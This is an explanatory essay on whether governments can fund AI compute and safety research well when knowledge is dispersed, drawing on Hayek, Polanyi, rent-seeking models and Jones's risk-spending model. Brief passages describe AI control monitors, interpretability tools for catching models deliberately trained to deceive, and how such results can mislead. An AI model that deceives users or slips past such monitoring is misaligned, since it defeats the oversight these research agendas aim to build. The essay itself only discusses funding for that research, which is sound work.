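# Public funding of AI compute and safety research when knowledge is dispersed

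## What governments pay for, and what they would have to know

Governments that fund AI compute and safety research use taxpayers' money to give chosen users computing power, pay for safety research, and change what AI companies do through tax relief, subsidies, prizes or purchases. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, most of it in the form of specialised chips in data centres. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to act as people intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do) and security (protecting it from theft and tampering). Capability research is meant to make systems able to do more. Frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

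Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, trace state funding of computing to the first supercomputers, which American defence agencies largely paid for and national laboratories used for work such as modelling the climate and simulating nuclear weapons. The buyer was close to the user, and a laboratory that needs to simulate a warhead knows fairly exactly what it needs from a computer. A ministry that wants AI to be safe is in a weaker position, because it cannot specify in detail what it is paying for, and private companies do most of the building.

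### Three kinds of spending

Governments provide compute to researchers and firms in several ways. Davies and Vipra define public compute as any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing. They sort these schemes into four types: large general-purpose supercomputers, machines specifically for AI work, networks of smaller regional centres, and vouchers or subsidies that users spend with commercial providers. In the United States, for example, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, combines government machines with computing that companies contribute. According to the National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026), NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

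Grants for safety research pay for people as well as machines. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, awarded its first grants, to 60 projects across eight countries, in February 2026. The fund holds over £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributes £5.6 million of that, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. So the money is only partly public, and some of it comes from companies whose products the research concerns.

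Incentives leave the work with the developer and change what it costs or earns. A tax credit lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. A prize pays whoever first achieves a stated result. In a purchase promise, the state commits to buy a product that meets a stated standard before anyone has made one. The simplest incentive is to make inputs cheaper. India's compute vouchers, part of the government's IndiaAI mission, do this by lowering the price users pay commercial providers. The vouchers also count as public compute, since the categories overlap. A voucher without conditions makes all AI work cheaper, whether or not it is safe. To change how a developer treats safety, the government would have to attach a condition and check that the developer met it.

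### The scale of the money

The natural yardstick is the capital spending of the largest technology companies, meaning what they spend on buildings and equipment, now mainly data centres and chips. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (Boston 25 News) gives Amazon's plan for 2026, and *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) gives the plan of Alphabet, Google's parent. Meta (2026) published its own forecast with its results. The table has only one quarter for Microsoft, from the Israeli news site ynet's Hebrew article *Alphabet missed the quarter's forecasts and burned cash at a high rate*. On the public side, the figure for EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, comes from Nagar and Eaves's *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025), which is not an official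 account.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Period | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Compute for researchers, public bodies and firms | about €7bn | 2021–27 | Nagar and Eaves, 7 August 2025 |
| UK Alignment Project | Safety research grants (public and private money) | over £27m | whole fund | Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 20 February 2026 |
| Amazon | Capital spending | about $220bn | 2026 | Boston 25 News, 29 October 2026 |
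| Alphabet | Capital spending | $195–205bn | 2026 | TechCentral.ie, 28 October 2026 |
| Meta | Capital spending | $135–145bn | 2026 | Meta, 21 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Capital spending | $45.2bn | July–September 2026 | ynet, 29 October 2026 |

EuroHPC's budget averages €1 billion a year, roughly two days of Amazon's capital spending. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) puts the big technology companies' combined AI spending this year at about $750 billion. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the whole Alignment Project fund in less than half an hour. Companies donate part of NAIRR, so it is easier to measure in machines than in money. Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that it offered the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, and thought this was probably too little for the country's researchers.

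The figures in the table are not directly comparable. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, much of what the companies build serves advertisers and cloud customers, and capital spending excludes researchers' salaries. The company figures also don't separate out safety, so the table doesn't give a ratio of safety to capability spending. It does show that a government of ordinary means will not change the field through the amount it spends. Public money will matter only if it pays for something the companies would not have funded, and governments need knowledge to identify what that is.

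### Reasons to pay, and ways to waste the money

The usual economic argument for funding research is that its results are often a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for others and people who do not pay cannot easily be excluded. Street lighting is the standard example, because a lamp shines as brightly for the second passer-by as for the first, and on people who pay no tax in that town. Nagar and Eaves explain that those who make such goods capture little of the financial return, so they need outside support to continue. A published method for testing whether a model is lying would fit the description well. Compute does not fit it, because an hour on a chip that one team uses is unavailable to every other team and the operator can lock anyone out, so "public compute" is public only in the sense that public money funds it.

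A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a baker spends a winter working out how to keep rye bread fresh for a week, and the baker across the road then copies the method. The town eats better bread, but the first baker may not bother with another experiment.

Subsidies also encourage rent-seeking, which is spending effort to obtain a favour from the state instead of producing something. For example, taxi owners might put off buying better cabs and hire a lobbyist to stop the city from issuing new licences. Davies and Vipra recommend insulating public compute strategies from industry lobbying and warn that vouchers may subsidise the companies that already dominate the market.

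Even an honest recipient may not have needed the subsidy. Additionality is the share of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose a city offers £100 to anyone who buys a bicycle, and 1,000 people claim it, but 800 of them would have bought one anyway. Additionality is then 20 per cent, and each extra bicycle has cost the city £500. The National Science Foundation reports that access to NAIRR enabled many teams to do research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. This claim of additionality may well be right, but it is the funder's own judgement, and testing it would require comparing those teams with similar teams that did not have access.

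Both kinds of waste stem from dispersed knowledge. The information needed for a good decision is split among many people, partly unspoken and changing, so no single body has all of it. In a town, for example, one plumber knows which streets have bad pipes, another can hear from the sound of a tank that a valve is about to fail, and a third learned this morning that the supplier has run out of a part. If the town hall sent them a questionnaire, it would collect the street names but little of the second plumber's skill, and the news about the part would be out of date before anyone had tabulated the answers.

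### Five things a funder would have to know

For AI compute and safety research, the missing knowledge comes under five heads.

1. Which research directions will work. Here even the best-placed people are guessing. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches. That would be odd advice from a company that already knew which approach was right.
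2. Who can do the work. Former supervisors and colleagues often know this, and much of what they know never reaches an application form.
3. What would be done anyway. Developers know their own research plans and have commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. Applicants have every reason to tell a funder that nothing will happen without the grant.
4. Whether a grant of compute will serve safety or capability. Among NAIRR's users is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. The National Science Foundation expects it to make AI systems more transparent and also to advance the next generation of AI innovation. Both could easily be true.
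5. How a success would be recognised. A new drug has patients who recover. A success in safety may consist of an accident that did not occur.

A funder could in principle learn how good a team is, or what a developer has budgeted for next year, by asking someone who knows and is willing to answer. But nobody yet knows which research direction works, because the research that would settle the question has not been done. The debate over whether officials can gather knowledge is therefore partly about how they should act when that knowledge does not exist yet.

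### Splitting £10 million

Imagine an official who has £10 million to divide between two safety agendas. One is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, in the hope of telling when the model is deceiving its users. The other is AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system so that it can do little damage even if its aims are bad. The official might begin with a rough formula for what each pound buys:

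*value per pound = additionality × chance that the direction works × quality of the team × share of the result that serves safety*

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, except that the last is negative if a project speeds up capability more than it helps safety. The official's illustrative guesses for interpretability are 0.3, 0.4, 0.75 and 0.8, with low additionality because developers already pay for much of this work. The product is 0.072, or about 7 pence of useful safety work per pound. The guesses for control are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which give 0.064, or a little over 6 pence, so interpretability comes out slightly ahead.

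Then the official hears over lunch that a frontier developer is about to double its interpretability team. Additionality for that agenda drops from 0.3 to 0.2, its value falls to under 5 pence, and control now ranks higher. One piece of private information, which the official got by luck, has reversed the decision.

The chance that a research direction works is much less certain than that. If one respected adviser gives interpretability a chance of 0.1 and another gives it 0.6, then its value on the original figures ranges from about 2 pence to about 11 pence. Refining the other guesses can't make up for a disagreement that large.

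The figure for team quality poses a different problem because it is an average. The 0.5 for control might cover one excellent group, rated 0.9, that can absorb £2 million, and several newcomers who would do much less with the rest. The first £2 million would then buy nearly 12 pence of value per pound, more than interpretability would on either estimate of additionality, and later pounds would buy far less. It would be sensible to fund that group first and then interpretability, but an official could do this only if they could tell the excellent group from the newcomers.

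If half of the money arrives as computing time, the interpretability team could use it to find out why models lose track of what they are doing in long tasks. A developer could then read the paper and fix the fault, making its product more capable. The control team could make monitoring cheap, allowing a company to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. Neither team would have broken a rule or misled anyone. The official put the share that serves safety at 0.8, but the true figure might have been 0.4 or even negative, and the official could not have known this from the proposals.

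The formula doesn't include how to recognise success, but without knowing that, nobody can correct the other numbers later. After three years, the interpretability team reports that its tool caught nine out of ten models that the team had trained to deceive. The control team reports that its monitors ran inside a company for a year without a serious incident. But deception that researchers planted may be easier to find than deception that arose by itself, and a year without a serious incident is also what one would expect if the system never tried to cause one. An official who cannot tell which of these results is a success will start the next funding round with the same guesses, and probably with more confidence in them.

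### Three positions

People who accept this description of the problem still disagree about what a government should do. Some argue that officials cannot know enough to direct the money well, and that trying to will mostly reward those who are good at asking for it. Others argue that markets will not pay for enough safety because so much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer, so an imperfect public funder is better than none. A third group argues that the state can pay and still leave the choices to those who know more, through funding rules such as tax credits, prizes and open calls (competitions in which applicants propose both the problem and the method).

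## The case that officials cannot know enough to direct the money

The sceptical position combines two arguments that economists developed separately, one about dispersed knowledge and one about the incentives behind rent-seeking. Either could hold without the other. Officials could fund the wrong work even if nobody lobbied them, and they could ignore lobbyists if they were perfectly informed. In practice the two problems make each other worse, because officials who cannot judge the work have to rely on the application, which is written to win the money.

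### What the price of tin does

The knowledge argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and grew out of a dispute about socialism. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), Ludwig von Mises had argued that a planner could not allocate resources efficiently without real market prices for machines and materials. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

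Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody ever has the data needed to calculate the best use of resources. If one mind knew every resource, every way of using it and everybody's preferences, the remaining problem would be one of logic. Economists know the solution, which is to move resources around until no further exchange between two uses would be an improvement. For computing time, that means shifting chip-hours from one team to another until no shift helps.

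Some of the missing data is scientific knowledge, which people can state as general rules. Hayek cares more about what he calls knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. The shipper's knowledge is not a general theory, but it lets him move goods that would otherwise have stayed on the quay. A ministry cannot collect such knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Circumstances also keep changing. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

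That person knows very little about the rest of the world, but can adjust to changes in it by responding to prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and a manufacturer of cans uses less tin without knowing or caring which happened. Some manufacturers switch to substitutes, which become scarcer, so their users economise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust sensibly to an event that perhaps a handful of them have heard of. Hayek allows that a single mind with all the information could conceivably have reached the same result, but nobody has all that information.

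When chips are scarce, their price rises, and a university team that rents them drops its least useful experiment. If the government gives the team free computing hours, the team loses that reason to economise, and the official who allots the hours has to find another way to learn which experiments matter. The official with £10 million who heard about a developer's plans over lunch gained exactly what Hayek meant by knowledge of time and place.

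But Hayek concedes that, for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts may have the best access to what is known, although he adds that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Whether a method for detecting deception in a model works is a scientific question, so the 1945 essay is a better argument against a ministry that assigns machines to teams than against an expert panel that judges methods.

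### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek's later work closes some of that gap. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he argued that competition brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, as well as passing on what people already know. Nobody would hold a race, an examination or a competition for a government contract if they knew in advance who would win. In his view, economists who begin with a given list of scarce goods assume what competition has to discover, which is what things are worth having and how scarce they are. People also often have skills they could not describe to a government agency, and they find out what they can do when they see what others want.

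The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979 anyway. People wanted it once it existed, and no survey could have collected that preference beforehand.

For a safety budget, this bears on the number that is hardest for the official to estimate, the chance that a research direction works. In a directed call, the funder names the problem or technology it wants, so the call can list only what somebody had already thought of when the funder wrote it. Better consultation would improve the list but couldn't add an idea that no one has had.

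Hayek acknowledges that the evidence for this is limited. Where we don't know the facts that competition is meant to discover, we can't measure how well it discovers them. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition do better than those that don't, and he thinks history strongly confirms that they do. Even if he is right about whole societies, we can learn little from that comparison about a grant programme inside a market economy. The lecture's argument counts against a public funder that chooses the winner before anyone has competed, but it doesn't rule out public funding, since government contracts and prizes are among Hayek's examples of competition.

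### A jigsaw puzzle with many helpers

Hayek wrote mainly about markets. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the corresponding argument about research. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) first shows that scientists who choose their own problems are still cooperating. People shelling peas would shell just as many if they were isolated from one another, but isolated scientists would each soon run out of good problems, because good problems come from other people's results.

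He then imagines many helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces equally among them fails because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving each helper a full set of duplicates is little better than having one person work alone. The helpers can finish quickly if they build a single puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others look for the next step it has opened up. If one person directs the whole group, the helpers lose their initiative and the team becomes only as effective as its director.

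An official who announces £4 million for interpretability and £6 million for control has divided the money in advance. Suppose the control teams discover in the first year that their monitors fail unless someone can read the model's internal reasoning. The next useful step would then be interpretability research, but the £6 million is already committed to control.

Polanyi supports this picture with two stories. In January 1945, a radio panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Within months, the atomic bomb became one. Later that year, a British funding committee asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools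 of research, which had almost no effect on the universities. He took the episode as proof that a central body cannot improve on scientists' own choices. It is a single case, told by a man who had opposed the plan from the beginning, so I would give more weight to his jigsaw analogy than to the Royal Society story.

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy depends on two conditions that AI safety meets only in part. First, helpers have to see each other's work. Frontier developers have commercial reasons to keep some of theirs private, so leaving safety research to the companies would not produce Polanyi's republic of science either. Second, helpers have to be able to tell when a piece fits. Polanyi thinks scientists can do this because their competence overlaps: each can assess the neighbouring fields, and chains of neighbours produce a shared opinion about what is good. He accepts that this opinion sometimes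 suppresses original work, but warns that where no sound opinion has formed, people build reputations on empty boasts. AI safety is a young field that has not settled how to recognise a success, so it may be close to that situation.

Polanyi also thought it impossible to guide research towards public welfare: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Read strictly, this rules out any budget for safety research. But he expressly excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories, and a lot of safety research, such as testing a particular model before release, is closer to that work than to pure science. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, recommends taking Polanyi's warnings seriously while moderating his main conclusions, which seems about right for this case.

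Polanyi says it makes no difference whether a grant comes from the state or a private donor, as long as scientific opinion guides it. Later writers were more critical of state funding. The biochemist Terence Kealey, in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), argued that state funding displaces private funding, and that companies would pay for research without it because they need their own scientists to use other people's findings. William Butos and Thomas McQuade, in *Government and Science: A Dangerous Liaison?* (2006), argued that a government that dominates funding steers research towards its own priorities and makes it less stable.

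Work on AI in the same tradition has mostly addressed the larger question of whether to plan an economy with the help of computers. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) and *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) both use Hayek's reasoning to argue against it. The argument loses some force when extended to safety grants, because a planned economy removes the alternatives to the plan, whereas the UK's Alignment Project leaves every other funder free to make different choices. The knowledge problem gets worse as the public funder's share of the field grows.

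### Bidding for £100 million

Even if an official had all the knowledge anyone could want to share, people would still spend resources trying to influence the decision. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) argues that the resources people spend on winning or preventing transfers are a loss to society. Economists had previously counted a tariff or a monopoly as a small loss, because most of the money merely passed from buyers to the protected firm. Tullock compares these transfers to theft. The stolen money still exists, but the burglar has used time and tools on the job and the householder has paid for locks.

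Anne Krueger gave this behaviour its name in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She studied import licences, which are valuable because they let holders import goods that others cannot get. Where a government allocates licences in proportion to factory size, companies build larger factories than they need, which wastes resources even without bribes or lobbying. A compute programme that favours applicants with large existing research groups could similarly lead applicants to hire more researchers than they need.

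Tullock later worked out how much people would spend. Suppose that n bidders compete for an award worth V, and that each bidder's chance of winning equals its share of everything spent on bidding. A bidder that spends x, while its rivals together spend Y, can expect to gain:

*V × x/(x + Y) − x*

It pays to raise the bid until the last pound adds exactly one pound to the expected prize, which happens when V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Equal bidders all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting that gives x = V(n − 1)/n² for each bidder and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together. For an award of £100 million:

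| Bidders | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £25m | £50m | £25m |
| 5 | £16m | £80m | £4m |
| 10 | £9m | £90m | £1m |

Five bidders therefore spend £80 million competing for £100 million, and four of them get nothing back. Each bid is still reasonable, because it costs £16 million and buys a one-in-five chance of £100 million, which is worth £20 million.

The result assumes that bidders are equally able, value the award equally, don't mind risk and can't recover what they spend. It also assumes that each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. Unequal bidders spend less in total. If one of two bidders values the award at only £50 million, for example, total spending falls from £50 million to about £33 million. If officials could see each project's merit directly, bidders would have no reason to spend on anything except merit, so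 officials' lack of knowledge contributes to the incentive problem.

V is what winning is worth to the winner, which can be less than the size of the grant because a research grant comes with an obligation to do research. If a laboratory wins £100 million and has to spend £90 million of it on work it would not otherwise have chosen, the prize is £10 million, and five bidders spend £8 million between them competing for it. With an unconditional subsidy to a company that would have done the work anyway, the prize is much closer to the full £100 million. By this reasoning, rent-seeking should be worst where additionality is lowest.

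Bidding may also produce something useful, such as a pilot experiment or a clearer research plan. If each pound spent on bidding produces 50 pence of benefit for other people, for instance because applicants publish their pilots, the bidders still spend £80 million but only £40 million is wasted. If the bidder keeps that benefit instead, each pound of bidding costs the bidder only 50 pence after the benefit, so the five bidders spend £160 million, recover half and are still £80 million out of pocket. A funder who wants less waste would therefore do better to have applicants publish their preliminary work than to rely on what they learn from bidding.

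The formula is an argument about incentives and does not measure what companies spend on lobbying. But it explains why a sceptic might oppose even a well-designed programme, since much of the cost falls on people who never receive a grant and is therefore missing from the programme's accounts.

### Safety has no price of its own

Hayek's tin example works because people pay for tin. When an AI system becomes more dangerous to people who have no dealings with its developer, no price rises to prompt more safety research. Hayek himself says that the market does not in general satisfy the ends most people consider more important before the less important ones. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues against him that the consequences of competitive innovation are inherently unpredictable, so its contribution to the common good is ambiguous. Competition may lead to new hazards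 as efficiently as it leads to new products.

Defenders of the position can reply that the state should create the missing price, which it can do without choosing research projects. If the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause, that harm has a price, and insurers who cover it stand to lose money if they misjudge which developers are careful. Philanthropists can fund work that no liability rule would encourage, and because there are many of them, one philanthropist's mistake does not become the policy of the whole field.

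How far this helps depends on liability and insurance rules for AI, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted in September 2025 had yet to be written. The state would have to write them, and would itself need to know what counts as harm and who caused it. Philanthropists, like officials, have no price to go by. A donor choosing between interpretability and control has to guess, just as the official with £10 million does. Philanthropy adds a variety of guesses, and a government could get some of that variety by funding through several independent bodies.

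I think Polanyi offers the sceptic a better reply. He regards the market as only one case of people adjusting to each other, and scientists do this without prices by reading each other's published results. So the lack of a price for safety does not by itself show that officials must steer the research. His argument leaves open who pays for the work and how findings get out of companies that would prefer to keep them private.

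### Whether AI could do the planner's work

A machine that reads everything might be able to gather knowledge that is too dispersed for an official to collect. This hope predates modern AI. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes Lange's proposal to solve the planner's equations on an electronic computer, which he expected to take less than a second.

The economist Daron Acemoglu mostly agreed with Hayek on this question in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Even if an AI system could do all the market's computing, which he calls a very big if, he would worry about the power it gave to a central authority. He points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukrainian grain in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much as possible, and five million people died. Acemoglu also notes that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change, and so with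 creating information as much as using it. But he challenges Hayek by arguing that a few large companies that build AI are centralising information, so keeping decisions decentralised may require regulation.

The case for the planner is stronger in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who put Hayek's argument into a formal model. A headquarters and N local managers each invest effort, and the question is who should own the assets. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the manager should own them, as Hayek would say. AI changes this in two ways. It turns know-how into data that can travel, so that Walmart's head office may now know more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a shopkeeper does. It also raises K, the number of local operations that headquarters can follow at once. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of local effort, and α the share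 of the uncoordinated value that a manager can achieve alone. Assuming that the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when:

*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

If headquarters can follow only one of five laboratories, each able to achieve 40 per cent of the value alone, coordination must multiply value more than eightfold for the condition to hold. A factor of 1.6 is enough if headquarters can follow all five. The model fits public grants only loosely, because a funder is not an owner, but it shows why processing power matters even if one accepts Hayek's premises.

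Hayek's defenders answer that such models leave out the knowledge that matters most. Boettke and Candela argue that computation cannot replace competitive discovery. Davidson distinguishes information, which AI collates very well, from knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular setting. The Cosmos Institute adds that somebody must decide what to record before a machine can learn from it, and that this decision already involves the judgement the planner hoped to automate. Dapprich and Greenwood, however, argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that greater computing power has important implications for whether planning is feasible.

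The defenders' claim about unspoken skill is weaker than it once was. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but the Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well. Davidson's case rests partly on what AI systems could not do in early 2024, and that part will soon be out of date. The claim that some knowledge appears only when somebody tries something is much stronger. But trying things does not require a market, since a public laboratory or an AI system working for a ministry can also run experiments. Competition adds the chance for people with different hunches to try them without first persuading the same official.

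Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, conditions that closely fit AI safety. Their retail examples involve familiar products and years of sales records, but a safety funder has few records of success, and the accidents it most wants to prevent may never have happened.

An AI assistant could still help the official with the £10 million a great deal. It could read every published paper and identify the small group that keeps producing results others build on, which is a large part of judging who can do the work. It could not report a research budget that a developer has chosen not to disclose. Applicants would use the same assistant to write more persuasive proposals. If the ministry rented its assistant from a frontier developer, it would also be relying on a company with an interest in how the money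 is spent.

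## The case that markets will not pay for enough safety

Supporters of public funding can accept Hayek's point that officials know less than the people who do the work. They argue that a developer may know exactly which safety experiment is worth running and still not run it, because most of the benefit would go to people who will never pay for it. In that case, leaving decisions to the best-informed people produces too little safety research, even if they choose well among the projects they fund.

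### Why companies underfund research

Economists made this argument about research in general long before anyone applied it to AI. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) deals with research that aims to understand something rather than to make a product. The results are often useful far from the industry that paid for them, and nobody can predict where. A company deciding whether to fund such research therefore weighs the full cost against only part of the likely benefit, because the rest may go to industries it has never dealt with.

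In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson later judged that much of the argument had held up. He had been partly wrong about patents, since companies do patent some basic results. A patent gives the discoverer more of the benefit, but it also stops others from using the discovery freely.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats research as the production of information and gives three reasons why companies will do too little of it. First, research is risky, and a company can't insure itself against failure without weakening its own incentive to succeed. Second, information costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, so any price high enough to pay for the research will put off some users. Third, the discoverer can keep only a fraction of the value, because no patent law could trace everyone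 who benefits. If tests show that a metal resists heat, the finding benefits everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, any inventor who tests related metals because of it, and anyone who profits from that inventor's work.

Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay. For example, a small laboratory might have proof that a developer's monitoring system fails, and offer to sell that proof to the developer. The developer can't tell whether the proof is worth £10,000 or £10 million without seeing it, but seeing it would reveal the failure.

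Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results are mainly useful to other researchers. A lot of interpretability work fits that description. He also had a partial answer to Hayek's argument about the tin market. Early in an inquiry, no line of research looks much better than another, so he thought it important to start with a wide variety and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This works well only if each team knows what the others have found. A can manufacturer can learn all it needs to know about a mine closure from the price of tin, but a control team has no price from which to learn that an interpretability method has just failed.

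### Harm that falls on outsiders

The arguments above also apply to battery research. AI developers have even less incentive to pay for safety research, because much of the harm it prevents would otherwise fall on people who have no dealings with them.

A test for a dangerous fault in AI models might cost £2 million to develop, save each of five developers £500,000 in repairs and lost customers, and spare outsiders £10 million of harm. No developer would fund the test alone, but the five could share the cost, since together they would save £2.5 million. So cooperation between companies can close the gap that Nelson and Arrow described. But if the test cost £4 million, the five would lose £1.5 million by funding it together, so they wouldn't do it, even though its total benefit would be £12.5 million. The outsiders would gain most, but they are too many and too scattered to organise a payment.

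Liability law could make the developers take the outsiders' £10 million into account, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the damages it might owe. For example, a developer worth £50 billion might run a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing £1 trillion of harm. The public's expected loss is £1 billion, while the developer's is only £50 million. Liability also can't cover human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

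### Scarce compute goes to uses with a known value

The argument also applies to computing time. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that the electricity available for AI in the United States in 2028 could answer at most about 2,200 short questions per day for every person in the world. They ask who should decide which questions get answered. Like Hayek, they credit the market with gathering dispersed information. But asking how bacteria resist antibiotics may earn the asker nothing, while asking how to get more clicks on an advertisement earns money immediately. Buyers also can't judge an exploratory answer before they have it, which biases the market towards uses whose value they know in advance. Litowitz and colleagues conclude that some public allocation is probably necessary where social and private value differ most.

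The case that markets will not pay for enough safety rests on principle rather than on measurements of how companies divide their compute. Uncertainty alone doesn't deter investors, since the big technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres without knowing what these will earn. Investors accept the risk because they will own whatever comes of it. They have less reason to fund an exploratory safety experiment, because its result is uncertain and, if it succeeds, most of the benefit goes to others.

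*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar case about science done by AI systems and recommends that governments build computing clusters only for foundational research. Such clusters would protect this research from commercial competition for chips but would not ensure that it served safety rather than capability.

### How much would be enough

A government that knows the market spends too little on safety still has to work out how much to spend. The economist Charles Jones approaches this question by valuing a life at about $10 million, as American agencies do when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000.

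The model in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. More spending on safety improves the chance of survival but leaves less to live on. The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use, and there:

*s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v*

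- *s* is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, so 1 − *s* is the share left for consumption.
- *η* (eta) is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.
- *δ* (delta) is the risk, meaning the probability of extinction.
- *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. With a life worth $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000, it is about 180.

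Jones first uses values he considers low. He sets *η* at 0.01, meaning 1 per cent more spending would lower a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. With *δ* at 1 per cent and *v* at 180, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

This is a shortcut, because effectiveness and the remaining risk both change as spending rises. In the full model, the baseline risk is 1 per cent, it arrives after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. A further number, *ξ* (xi), is the fraction of that removable half that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets *ξ* at 0.5. The optimum is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. These are his results when he changes one assumption at a time:

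| Change to the baseline | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk (*ξ* = 0.2) | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk (*ξ* = 0.8) | 12.5 |
| People also value one future generation the size of today's population | 29.5 |

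Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the risk and 0 to 0.99 for *ξ*. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, an average that includes many runs favouring very large budgets. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent.

### How effective the money has to be

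Spending should be zero if even the first dollar does less good than it would as consumption. In Jones's model, that happens when:

*−ln(1 − ξ) × T × W < 1*

Here *T* is the number of years before the risk arrives, and *W* is what it would be worth to remove all the removable risk, again in years of consumption. The logarithm (ln) appears because each further year's GDP eliminates the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left, so the first dollars do slightly more good than the later ones. To find *W*, Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to roughly 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future. Half of a 1 per cent risk, times 120, is 0.6. With *T* at 10, the condition becomes −ln(1 − *ξ*) < 1/6, which means that *ξ* is below about 0.15. (Jones's own approximation, which replaces the logarithm with *ξ*,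 gives 0.17.)

In the model, the country should spend 7.2 per cent of its GDP if *ξ* is 0.2 and nothing if it is 0.15. No experiment could distinguish between those two values, so anyone who doubts that the money would be effective can't use the model to decide whether to spend it.

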